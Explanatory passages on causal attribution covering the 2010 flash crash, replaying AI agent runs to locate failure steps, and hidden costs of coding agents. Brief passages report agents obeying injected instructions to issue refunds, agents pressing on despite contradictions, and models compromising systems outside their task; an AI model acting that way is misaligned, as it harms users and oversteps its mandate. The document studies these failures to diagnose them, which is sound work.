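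A market can also have a threshold at which a small action has a large effect. Aldrich and colleagues compare the crash to systems near a critical point, which are often illustrated by adding grains to a pile of sand one at a time. Most grains do nothing, but eventually one starts a landslide. That grain passes the but-for test, though it is no different from the others, and knowing how steep the pile is helps more in preventing the next landslide than knowing which grain started the last one. Aldrich and colleagues write that any of millions of actions that day could have set off the crash.

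Nobody can rerun 6 May without one trader, so the nearest substitute is to compare that day with others. On 9 August 2011, traders were similarly nervous and the exchange handled a then-record number of messages, but there was no flash crash, so heavy message traffic is not enough to cause one.

Comparing the order's speed with that of similar orders is more useful. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a *New York Times* report that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, whereas this one took about 20 minutes. That is an average of 3,750 contracts a minute instead of the usual 250. The difference suggests that the speed of the sale mattered more than its size, though it isn't proof, because market conditions also differed. A fund manager or an exchange can still limit the speed of a sale without knowing exactly what caused the crash.

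Even the recovery has two plausible causes. CME credits its five-second trading pause, which gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later during the crash. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labeled as late. Traders who had withdrawn because prices made no sense might have come back once the reports were marked late. The pause and the labeling came too close together for timing alone to separate their effects, and Aldrich and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

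### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The E-mini trades on a single exchange, but US shares trade on about a dozen, each with its own records. In 2012, partly in response to the crash, the SEC adopted a rule that created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Unlike the café chain and the wholesaler, brokers and exchanges are legally required to report when an order arrives, moves to another firm, changes, or ends in a trade or cancellation. The database links these reports with order identifiers, so a regulator can follow one order through several companies.

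The database would make it much easier to trace how a crash spread through individual shares. But it does not cover futures, so it would have contained neither Waddell & Reed's order nor Sarao's. The CFTC already had account-level records of E-mini trades, but those records did not settle what caused the 2010 crash.

The audit trail has also cost much more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) gives a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year, compared with budgets of more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026. Exchanges often pass their share of the cost on to brokers. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025 after Citadel Securities and a trade group sued, but put its decision on hold. The SEC has since approved a new plan that bases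 fees on the number of shares traded.

The privacy objection is that a single database of everyone's trades would be valuable to thieves and could let the government watch people who are not suspected of anything. SIFMA's *The CAT’s Out of Sync* also raises the issue of protecting sensitive data, although SIFMA represents the securities industry, which bears much of the cost. The SEC has now addressed much of this objection. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, writes in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the agency has eliminated the reporting of personally identifiable information. A regulator who finds a suspicious order will therefore probably have to ask the broker for the customer's name.

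Some of the savings come from amendments approved in March, which reduced data retention and some processing, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). Shorter retention could hamper slow investigations, such as the one that led to charges against Sarao almost five years after the crash.

Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* that the SEC plans to change the audit trail's funding again, rescind the 2012 rule and consider whether it has the resources to oversee the system itself. According to Accounting Today, the changes are unlikely before late 2027.

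## Replaying agent runs to find the step that caused a failure

Because an AI agent is software, its developers can often restart it from the middle of a run. Suppose a team of agents gives a wrong answer after fifty steps. The developers can read the transcript and judge which step went wrong, or change a step and run the agents again. Reading takes far fewer resources, and most published methods rely on it.

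### Finding the step by reading the transcript

The usual benchmark for this task is Who&When, which researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and elsewhere published in 2025. It contains 184 transcripts of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), 126 of the transcripts come from automatically assembled teams and average 8.7 steps, while the other 58 come from teams that people designed and average 51.6 steps.

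Experts read the transcripts and marked the "decisive error" in each, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. They also recorded which agent took that step. When they were unsure, they discussed the case and agreed on one answer. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments, so the labels record what the experts believed would have happened.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps. A model could read the whole transcript at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first decisive error, or keep choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. A model can name the right agent but the wrong step because one agent may act many times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points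 out.

Very simple rules do about as well at finding the step. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging* found that always choosing the longest step is right 18–19% of the time. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task found the step that caused the failure in 17.2% of the hand-designed teams' runs, the same share as GPT-4o.

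Accuracy has risen considerably since 2025, partly because the models have improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the whole transcript, and it found the step that caused the failure in 46.4% of the automatically assembled teams' runs. Accuracy was higher when an agent first turned the transcript into a graph whose links show where later work inherited something harmful from earlier work. Another agent then followed the links back from the failure and moved the blame to an earlier step only if the transcript supported it.

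*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the transcript through a language model, records the model's internal activity at each step, and trains a small network to recognise the activity that goes with decisive errors, rather than asking a model for a written judgement. *AgenTracer* uses replay, but only to make training data. It reruns agents with corrected or deliberately faulty actions and trains a small model on the results.

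| Method | Exact step found, automatically assembled teams | Exact step found, hand-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 6% |
| Longest step | 18% | 19% |
| Small model trained on replayed runs | 37% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole transcript | 46% | 22% |
| Network reading a model's internal activity | 45% | 33% |
| Agents building and searching a graph | 55% | 29% |

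It is unclear which method is best on the longer transcripts. The graph method was correct on 17 of 58 runs (29%), about two fewer than the method that scored 33%. With so few runs, the graph method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 42%.

A newer method may be better still. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report in *CoLFA* that it has higher step accuracy than ten earlier methods that they reran under the same conditions. But those ten included neither of the two strongest methods in the table. On Who&When, they also gave the model the correct answer to the agents' task, which Bakish and colleagues did not do.

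Models do much better on errors that researchers have planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly repeating the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. After training on some of these failures, Jin and colleagues' method found 91.4% of the errors in others. Random choice finds about 26%, and a planted error may stand out more than an agent's own mistake would. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would do on natural failures.

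The labels are also open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every harmful step in 289 failed runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. Models allowed to give several answers matched the experts' range of views fairly well, and the paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated models. That is plausible, but allowing several attempts and accepting several answers also produces more matches by luck. Even when a model and an expert pick the same step, correcting it might not have saved the run.

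### Changing one action and running the agent again

The cause of a failure can be hard to identify even from many transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines 9,199 runs in which attackers got an agent to do something unsafe. In 84.9% of them, the harmful instructions reached the agent through a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the high share does not show that services are particularly dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether attacks through services worked more or less often than others.

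A counterfactual replay tests the suspected cause by changing it:

1. The investigator chooses a step and a replacement action.
2. The software restores the agent's surroundings, such as files and databases, to their state just before that step, and gives the agent its transcript up to that point.
3. The software carries out the replacement action and lets the agent continue by itself. It repeats this several times, because the agent may choose differently each time.
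4. The software returns to the same point, carries out the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue several times.
5. The investigator subtracts the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

The reruns in step 4 are a control. An agent that failed once may succeed on another try even if nobody corrects anything, and without these reruns the investigator would credit that success to the replacement.

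In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this procedure to score diagnoses without expert labels. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the shop by repeating every action before that step, and checks that each response is identical to the original before making the replacement.

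The best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. These results apply to persistent failures, because Canale and Soulis left out failures that the agent often avoided when it tried again. Of 124 ordinary failures, 78 recurred often enough to count as systematic, and 62 of those passed a further check.

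Models that diagnose failures well also don't necessarily prevent them well. Five models monitored runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing completed failures but the worst of the five as a live supervisor, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. A model diagnosing a completed run knows that the run failed and can see what followed each step, but a live supervisor must act without this information.

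A replacement that works may not correct the original mistake. An agent might misread a refund policy at step 10, and the investigator might fix the run at step 40 by making the agent reread the policy. Canale and Soulis would give this full credit, since they measure whether an intervention helps, not whether it targets the earliest cause. Someone who wants to prevent the misreading would still have to go back to step 10.

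Investigators can also change what the agent remembers instead of what it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A transcript could show that the model had failed to correct itself, but not that it would have corrected the same claim from another source.

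### A worked example with twenty reruns

Suppose that a café chain's purchasing agent orders lids that do not fit the cups. At step 6 it had opened an old product list. An engineer restores the run to the moment before step 6 and makes the agent open the current list instead. In 20 reruns (the numbers are invented), the agent orders the right lids 12 times. In another 20 reruns with the old list, it orders them four times. The estimated effect of the current list is

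12/20 − 4/20 = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

An effect is defined as the difference between two outcomes, and this is that difference averaged over reruns. Without the placebo, the engineer might have credited the new list with all 12 successes. The agent still fails in eight of 20 reruns with the new list, so the list cannot be its only problem.

With so few reruns, chance could account for part of the difference. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the engineer repeated the whole experiment, is

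√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) ≈ 0.14

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.12 to 0.68. The engineer can be fairly confident that the current list helps, but can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. With 80 reruns of each kind, the interval would be half as wide. With five of each, as in ReplayRCA, the same success rates would give an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.95, which includes zero. Five reruns are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but they are usually too few to judge a single failure.

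The engineer had a good reason to suspect step 6. Testing every step instead would take 66 × 40 = 2,640 reruns for a run of 66 steps (the average in ReplayRCA). Even if no step mattered, about three would appear to matter at the usual 5% level.

The rule for deciding that a step matters can also produce false positives. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. This works if everything after the step is deterministic. But if the agent recovers by itself one time in five, five useless replacements have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one success. Where CausalFlow cannot execute the later steps, it predicts their results, so the verdict again depends on a prediction.

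*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lets the agent make the same decision again, which avoids the need to invent a replacement. Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order at step 1, decides at step 2 to obey a hidden instruction to refund it, issues the refund at step 3 and confirms it at step 4. If the agent obeys such instructions half the time, rerunning it from step 2 prevents half of the bad refunds, while rerunning it from step 3 prevents none. Rerunning it from step 1 also prevents half, even though the lookup was harmless, because the agent has to make the step 2 decision again.

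Shah therefore blames the latest step where deciding again still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. A placebo would also rule out step 1. The agent goes on to make a bad refund half the time whether it repeats the lookup or keeps the original one, so the difference is zero.

### Whether the change would have helped in this run

The engineer's experiment shows how often the current product list would help, but a manager couldn't tell from the success rates alone whether it would have helped in the run that actually failed. If those rates are exact, then out of 100 runs, 20 would succeed and 80 would fail with the old list, while 60 would succeed with the current list.

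The current list would prevent 40 of the 80 failures if the 20 runs that succeed with the old list would also succeed with the current one, and 60 of the 80 if those 20 would all fail with it. The probability that it would have prevented this particular failure is therefore between 50% and 75%. As with the late flour, more reruns would not narrow this range.

To narrow the range, the engineer has to keep the run's randomness the same. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. An ordinary rerun uses new random numbers for these picks, whereas a counterfactual version of the actual run would reuse the original ones and change only the action.

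*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses Gumbel-max sampling to reuse the original run's random numbers in the replay. The software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the original run picked A. If the changed action raises A's probability to 70%, the replay always picks A again, whereas a rerun with new random numbers would pick B 30% of the time. If the change lowers A's probability to 50%, the replay still picks A five times in six (0.5/0.6).

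If nobody stored the random numbers used to sample the model's text, an investigator can draw new ones that are consistent with that text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for doing this. Any conclusion about what would have happened in this run then depends on the assumption that the model used the sampling method in the algorithm. A different method could give each text the same probability but lead to a different conclusion, and the investigator could not tell from the transcript which was right.

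The method also favours the original wording. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that it always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose. This is reasonable for a small change to a sentence, but less so when the agent has opened a different document and needs to write about something else. Once the two texts diverge, the random number that picked the fiftieth word in one picks an unrelated word in the other, so it is no longer clear what it means to keep the randomness the same.

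The agent's environment can also behave randomly, and a replay can easily fail to reproduce that randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies were identical to the saved states and behaved identically to one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

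The saved states had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all 24 copies matched the original run. The final result was the same throughout, so a developer who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed it either, because they all made the same error.

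Reruns used to estimate a step's average effect only have to succeed as often as the original system would. Measuring its effect in a single run requires reproducing that run exactly, which may be impossible with a model on a vendor's servers. Shah points out that such a model's output can vary even with randomness turned off, partly because the calculation depends on how many requests the server handles together. An investigator can repeat a run exactly by running the model on their own machine with a fixed random seed.

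### Dividing an effect among several agents

Suppose one agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and another agent makes the folder public. The list leaks only if both act. Each action's but-for effect is therefore the whole harm, as with the causes of the Kiro outage. These effects cannot be used as each action's share of the harm.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among several contributors. The investigator introduces the actions one at a time, notes how much harm each one adds, and averages each action's added harm over all possible orders.

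| Order | Added by the copying agent | Added by the sharing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, then sharing | 0 | 1 |
| Sharing, then copying | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

With real agents, removing an action usually means letting the agent decide again, and it may do the same thing. Suppose that each agent would repeat its harmful action 30% of the time. If both decide again, the list leaks with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one action stays fixed and the other agent decides again, the probability is 0.3, and if both actions stay fixed it is 1. Each agent's share is then

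½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The shares add up to 0.91, the combined effect of the two actions. Shah tested his software on an artificial case with the same total. It estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered, and nearly zero for a step that did not. Calculating the shares exactly takes far more reruns as the number of agents grows. Ten agents can form 1,024 combinations, so Shah's software samples some of the orders.

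A Shapley share does not show whether stopping one agent would have prevented the harm. In the original case, stopping either agent would have prevented the leak. If either agent could have leaked the list alone, just as either cup order was enough to push the flour off the van, stopping one would not have prevented it. The shares would still average one half each, because whichever action comes first adds the whole leak and the other adds nothing. Equal shares also do not imply equal fault. The copying agent may have been doing a routine task in a folder that it had every reason to think was private.

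The Shapley calculation treats the two actions as separate contributions, but often one agent acts because of what another has done. In *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), Triantafyllou and colleagues measure how much of an action's effect passes through the reactions of chosen agents. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), from the same group, uses this measure to split an action's total effect into a part that passes through the later actions of all agents and a part through changes in their surroundings.

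Suppose a shop's pricing agent halves the price of coffee by mistake, and an advertising agent sees the low price and promotes the coffee. The shop loses €100. It would have lost nothing without the price cut, so the total effect of the cut is €100. To divide this loss, the investigator imagines a case in which the price is still halved but the advertising agent behaves as it would have at the normal price. If the shop loses €60 in that case, the advertising agent's reaction accounts for €40 of the €100. The other €60 comes from selling coffee too cheaply to people who would have bought it anyway.

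If several agents had reacted, the method would also divide the €40 among them, using rules that a fair division should satisfy. The shop could use the result to decide where to add a check. If the advertising agent had questioned unusual prices, the shop would have saved at most €40, whereas a check on the pricing agent could have prevented the whole loss.

The mixed case never happens by itself, and ordinary records of the agents' behaviour are generally not enough to work out its result. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the effects can be calculated under an assumption called noise monotonicity. Roughly, this means the possible results have an order, and a higher value of the hidden noise never moves a result down that order. The assumption may be reasonable for sales figures, but it is harder to defend for a language model, because its possible messages have no natural order.

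### Where replay stops working

A small change in a run can alter every step after it. If the purchasing agent opens a different product list, it may also choose another supplier, run into a broken web page and fail for reasons unrelated to the list. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore treats reruns of the whole task as hard to interpret and compares only the agent's next decision. It keeps the run fixed up to that point, changes what the agent can see, and samples many decisions for each version. This removes most of the unrelated variation and requires far fewer resources, but the investigator learns only what the agent would do next, not whether the task would have succeeded.

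Sometimes only the next few actions matter, as when Anthropic reran its research model to see whether it would back off from a real company.

An edited transcript can also contradict the state of the agent's environment. Suppose an agent deleted a file at step 5, and an investigator removes the deletion from the transcript to see whether the agent would have behaved better at step 20. If the file is still missing, the agent is in a situation that could never have arisen, with a record of a file it cannot find. To learn what difference the deletion made, the investigator has to restore the file as well, or restart the run from before step 5.

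Few researchers restore a run in this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures by method. One model identified one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other identified three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that researchers who do rerun agents do not report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run.

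Replay is hardest when the agent has affected people and companies outside the developer's control. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses imitations, and the shop that Canale and Soulis built exists only in software. If a developer reran an agent against a live service, the agent would send real emails and place real orders, and the service would have changed since the original run. An imitation avoids both problems, but its programmer has to decide how it responds. If a simulated warehouse always ships an order the same day, a large order will displace the flour in every replay because of how the programmer wrote the simulation.

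The café chain could still use replay to find out whether its agent would have ordered fewer cups with a different stock figure, but replay wouldn't show what the warehouse employee would have done with a smaller order. Her actions on other mornings when the van was equally full would be better evidence of that.

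## Coding agents: what a task score leaves out

Anyone who replays an agent run needs a way to tell whether each rerun succeeded. This is usually easy for coding agents, because a program can test the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, an agent gets a reported problem from a real open-source project and must write a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The grader then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, to check whether the agent has fixed it too. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the developers' fix, to check whether the agent has broken something else.

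Rerunning the tests that passed before the patch is a basic check for side effects, but it covers only behaviour that somebody has written a test for. A patch can make a project harder to read, duplicate an existing function or take a reviewer an extra hour to check without changing the score. These effects are externalities. The score depends on a few variables at one moment, while the agent's action changes others, often later and for other people. If developers also train agents on such scores, the training doesn't reward the agents for avoiding these effects.

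### One patch counted in hours

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix how an ordering system rounds prices (the numbers here are invented). Writing the patch by hand would take six hours. With the agent it takes two, and the patch passes every test. But the agent has written a new rounding function although the project already had one, so the reviewer needs two hours instead of one to understand the patch. Anyone who later changes the rounding has to find and change both functions, which takes 4.5 hours instead of three.

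| Who spends the time | Patch written by hand | Patch written by the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Later maintainers, over three changes | 9 | 13.5 | +4.5 |
| Total | 16 | 17.5 | +1.5 |

The author saves four hours, but everyone together loses one and a half. If there are *k* later changes to the rounding code, the total difference is

−4 + 1 + 1.5*k*

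The agent saves time overall if there is at most one such change, breaks even at two and loses time with three or more. Nobody knows *k* when the reviewer approves the patch. The maintainer who loses 90 minutes next year will probably blame messy code in general and have no reason to look for the agent run that produced the second function.

The table also leaves out people outside the project. If the agent's patch comes out a few days sooner, some customers avoid paying the wrong amount, and the task score doesn't include that benefit either.

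### Measuring side effects against a world where the agent did nothing

Researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents were common, mostly with simulated agents moving around a small grid. In a typical example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and breaks a vase on the way, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases but cannot list everything worth protecting, so the researchers looked for a general penalty.

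Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, R(*b*, *s*) − R(*c*, *s*))

Here *c* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in. R measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is large.

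The measure can also reflect a delay. Suppose R falls by 10% for each hour of work. If the second function lengthens a later change to the rounding code from three hours to 4.5, R drops from 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 to 0.9^4.5 ≈ 0.62, which adds about 0.11 to the penalty for that state, before averaging.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a set of extra goals instead of every possible state. Their penalty is proportional to

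Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing, in state *s*. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power that its task doesn't require. In small grid worlds, the method prevented several kinds of side effect even when a computer had chosen the extra goals at random.

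Both penalties depend on the baseline, and every obvious choice has problems. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. For example, if a person is about to eat a meal, the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the food away, because the meal would be gone for good once eaten.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match that outcome.

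Both teams chose to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Krakovna later pointed out that this baseline also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. If the agent opens a door and the wind is about to blow a vase over, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. Similarly, a coding agent would have no reason to remove a duplicate function it had just written.

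Comparing a coding agent's work with "nothing" is ambiguous, as it was with the café chain's order, because "nothing" could mean no patch or a patch written by hand. The agent's patch takes two more hours of the reviewer's time than no patch and one more hour than a handwritten patch.

These penalties are also hard to apply to externalities because both measure what the agent itself can still do. A fast agent could remove the second rounding function in a minute, so its penalty would be tiny, even though the function adds an hour and a half of work for each later maintainer. To include that extra work, a designer would have to model the maintainers' abilities.

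More recent tests use language-model agents and ordinary software. *OS-Harm* (2025), by Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, gave agents 150 tasks on a desktop computer, with programs such as an email client and a code editor. A language model judged each run separately for task completion and safety. *Just Do It!?* (2025), by Shayegani and colleagues, tested nine models on 90 tasks in which a sensible agent would notice a problem, such as a contradictory instruction. On average, the agents showed a tendency to press on anyway in about 81% of cases. These models are now more than a year old, and not every such case harms anyone. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise systems outside their task, which measures a single side effect more directly.

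Such tests add a second score to the task score, and they work with agents that people use. However, the designer has to decide beforehand what counts as harm, the problem the general penalties were meant to solve. The tests also end when the run ends. In an isolated environment, testers could at least run the same computer with and without the agent and list every file that differs. This would reveal the second rounding function but not the extra hour the reviewer spent.

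### Patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers would merge

An open-source maintainer decides which changes to accept into a project and usually has to deal with the results. METR used maintainers' decisions as a second standard in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it into the main code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

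Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher under the automated grader than under the maintainers.

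How much of this gap is an externality depends on the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught. Others broke unrelated code or were badly written by the project's standards, which would have created problems for other people. The share of each kind varied between models, and GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models.

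In an earlier study, METR compared the two standards on 18 much harder tasks, using one model and its own staff as reviewers. None of the patches that passed the tests was ready to merge, and METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to make one ready. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the original human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the newer one.

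The newer study probably makes the agents look worse than they would in practice, because they had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR presents the result as a warning against taking benchmark scores literally and does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable patches. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request may also reject a correct solution, because they were written to check one particular change.

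### How much of the extra code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from individual lines of code to finished releases. It matches each developer who starts using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compares what happens next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

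| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator who counted commits would report a gain of 180%, and one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model, the output of one step combines with human effort at the next, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If code (X) and human effort (H) had equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, output at one step would be

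Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code (X) and human effort (H) both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it to 1.26.

This explanation fits the figures well, but others could contribute. Agents may write longer code for the same result, and a project does not need a new release for every extra commit. A smaller rise in releases also doesn't harm anyone in itself. The additional code would create an externality if other people had to spend more time dealing with it, but this study does not measure that time.

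Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The share of new apps with almost no users increased. The extra apps might be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which. If total use is fixed, one developer's additional users come partly from another developer's app. A study comparing those two developers would record a gain for the first even though total use across the market had not risen.

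### What happened to reviewers at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company already encouraged the use of AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so the researchers think the company's results are closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

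The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The average effect over the whole period was 42% in the simplest version of the analysis and about 14% in one of the strictest.

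The extra pull requests don't seem to have been made just to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of bug fixes grew faster than the total. The company also didn't revert a larger share of its changes afterwards.

The cost appeared in review, where the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and since the pull requests were also larger, the count understates the additional reading. The company dealt with this mainly by having people read less:

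- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

A typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company's official measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, did not reflect this.

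It is harder to say whether less reading did harm. Reversals and follow-up fixes show problems that appear within days or weeks, so the study is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It cannot rule out outages, or code that becomes hard to maintain after a few years. Reviewing code is also one of the ways colleagues learn how a system works, and measuring reversals would not show a loss of that knowledge.

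Other studies measured later problems more directly and got different results. *Speed at the cost of quality* (2026), by He, Miller and colleagues, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Development sped up sharply, but only for a couple of months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The added complexity seems to have caused part of the later slowdown. A related study found a similar lasting rise in warnings and complexity after projects began to use autonomous agents.

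On the other hand, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which developers added a feature to a program with or without an AI assistant, and different developers then extended the results without AI. The second group took about as long with either kind of code. This is the comparison that the last row of the rounding example requires, but it covered only one handover of a small program. It also tested assistants, which leave more of the decisions to a person than agents do. The complexity found in the Cursor projects built up over months of changes, so both results could be right.

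Some developers have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the rule that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Under this rule there are no reviewer hours to count, but users or the staff who respond to outages must deal with any defects that reviewers would have caught.

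### Comparing developers who share reviewers

If a productivity study gives agents to some developers and compares them with the rest, the agents can affect both groups. Developers on the same team review one another's code, so if agents produce more code to review, everyone has less time to write their own. This is interference, as when the café chain's branches shared one van.

Suppose that ten developers each have 120 hours a month and share all reviewing equally. A pull request takes ten hours to write by hand and two to review. With an agent it takes five hours to write, but four to review because the code is longer and less familiar. (The numbers are again invented.)

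| Who has an agent | Pull requests a month, developers with agents | Pull requests a month, developers without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 |
| Half the team | 16 | 8 |
| Everyone | 13.3 | – |

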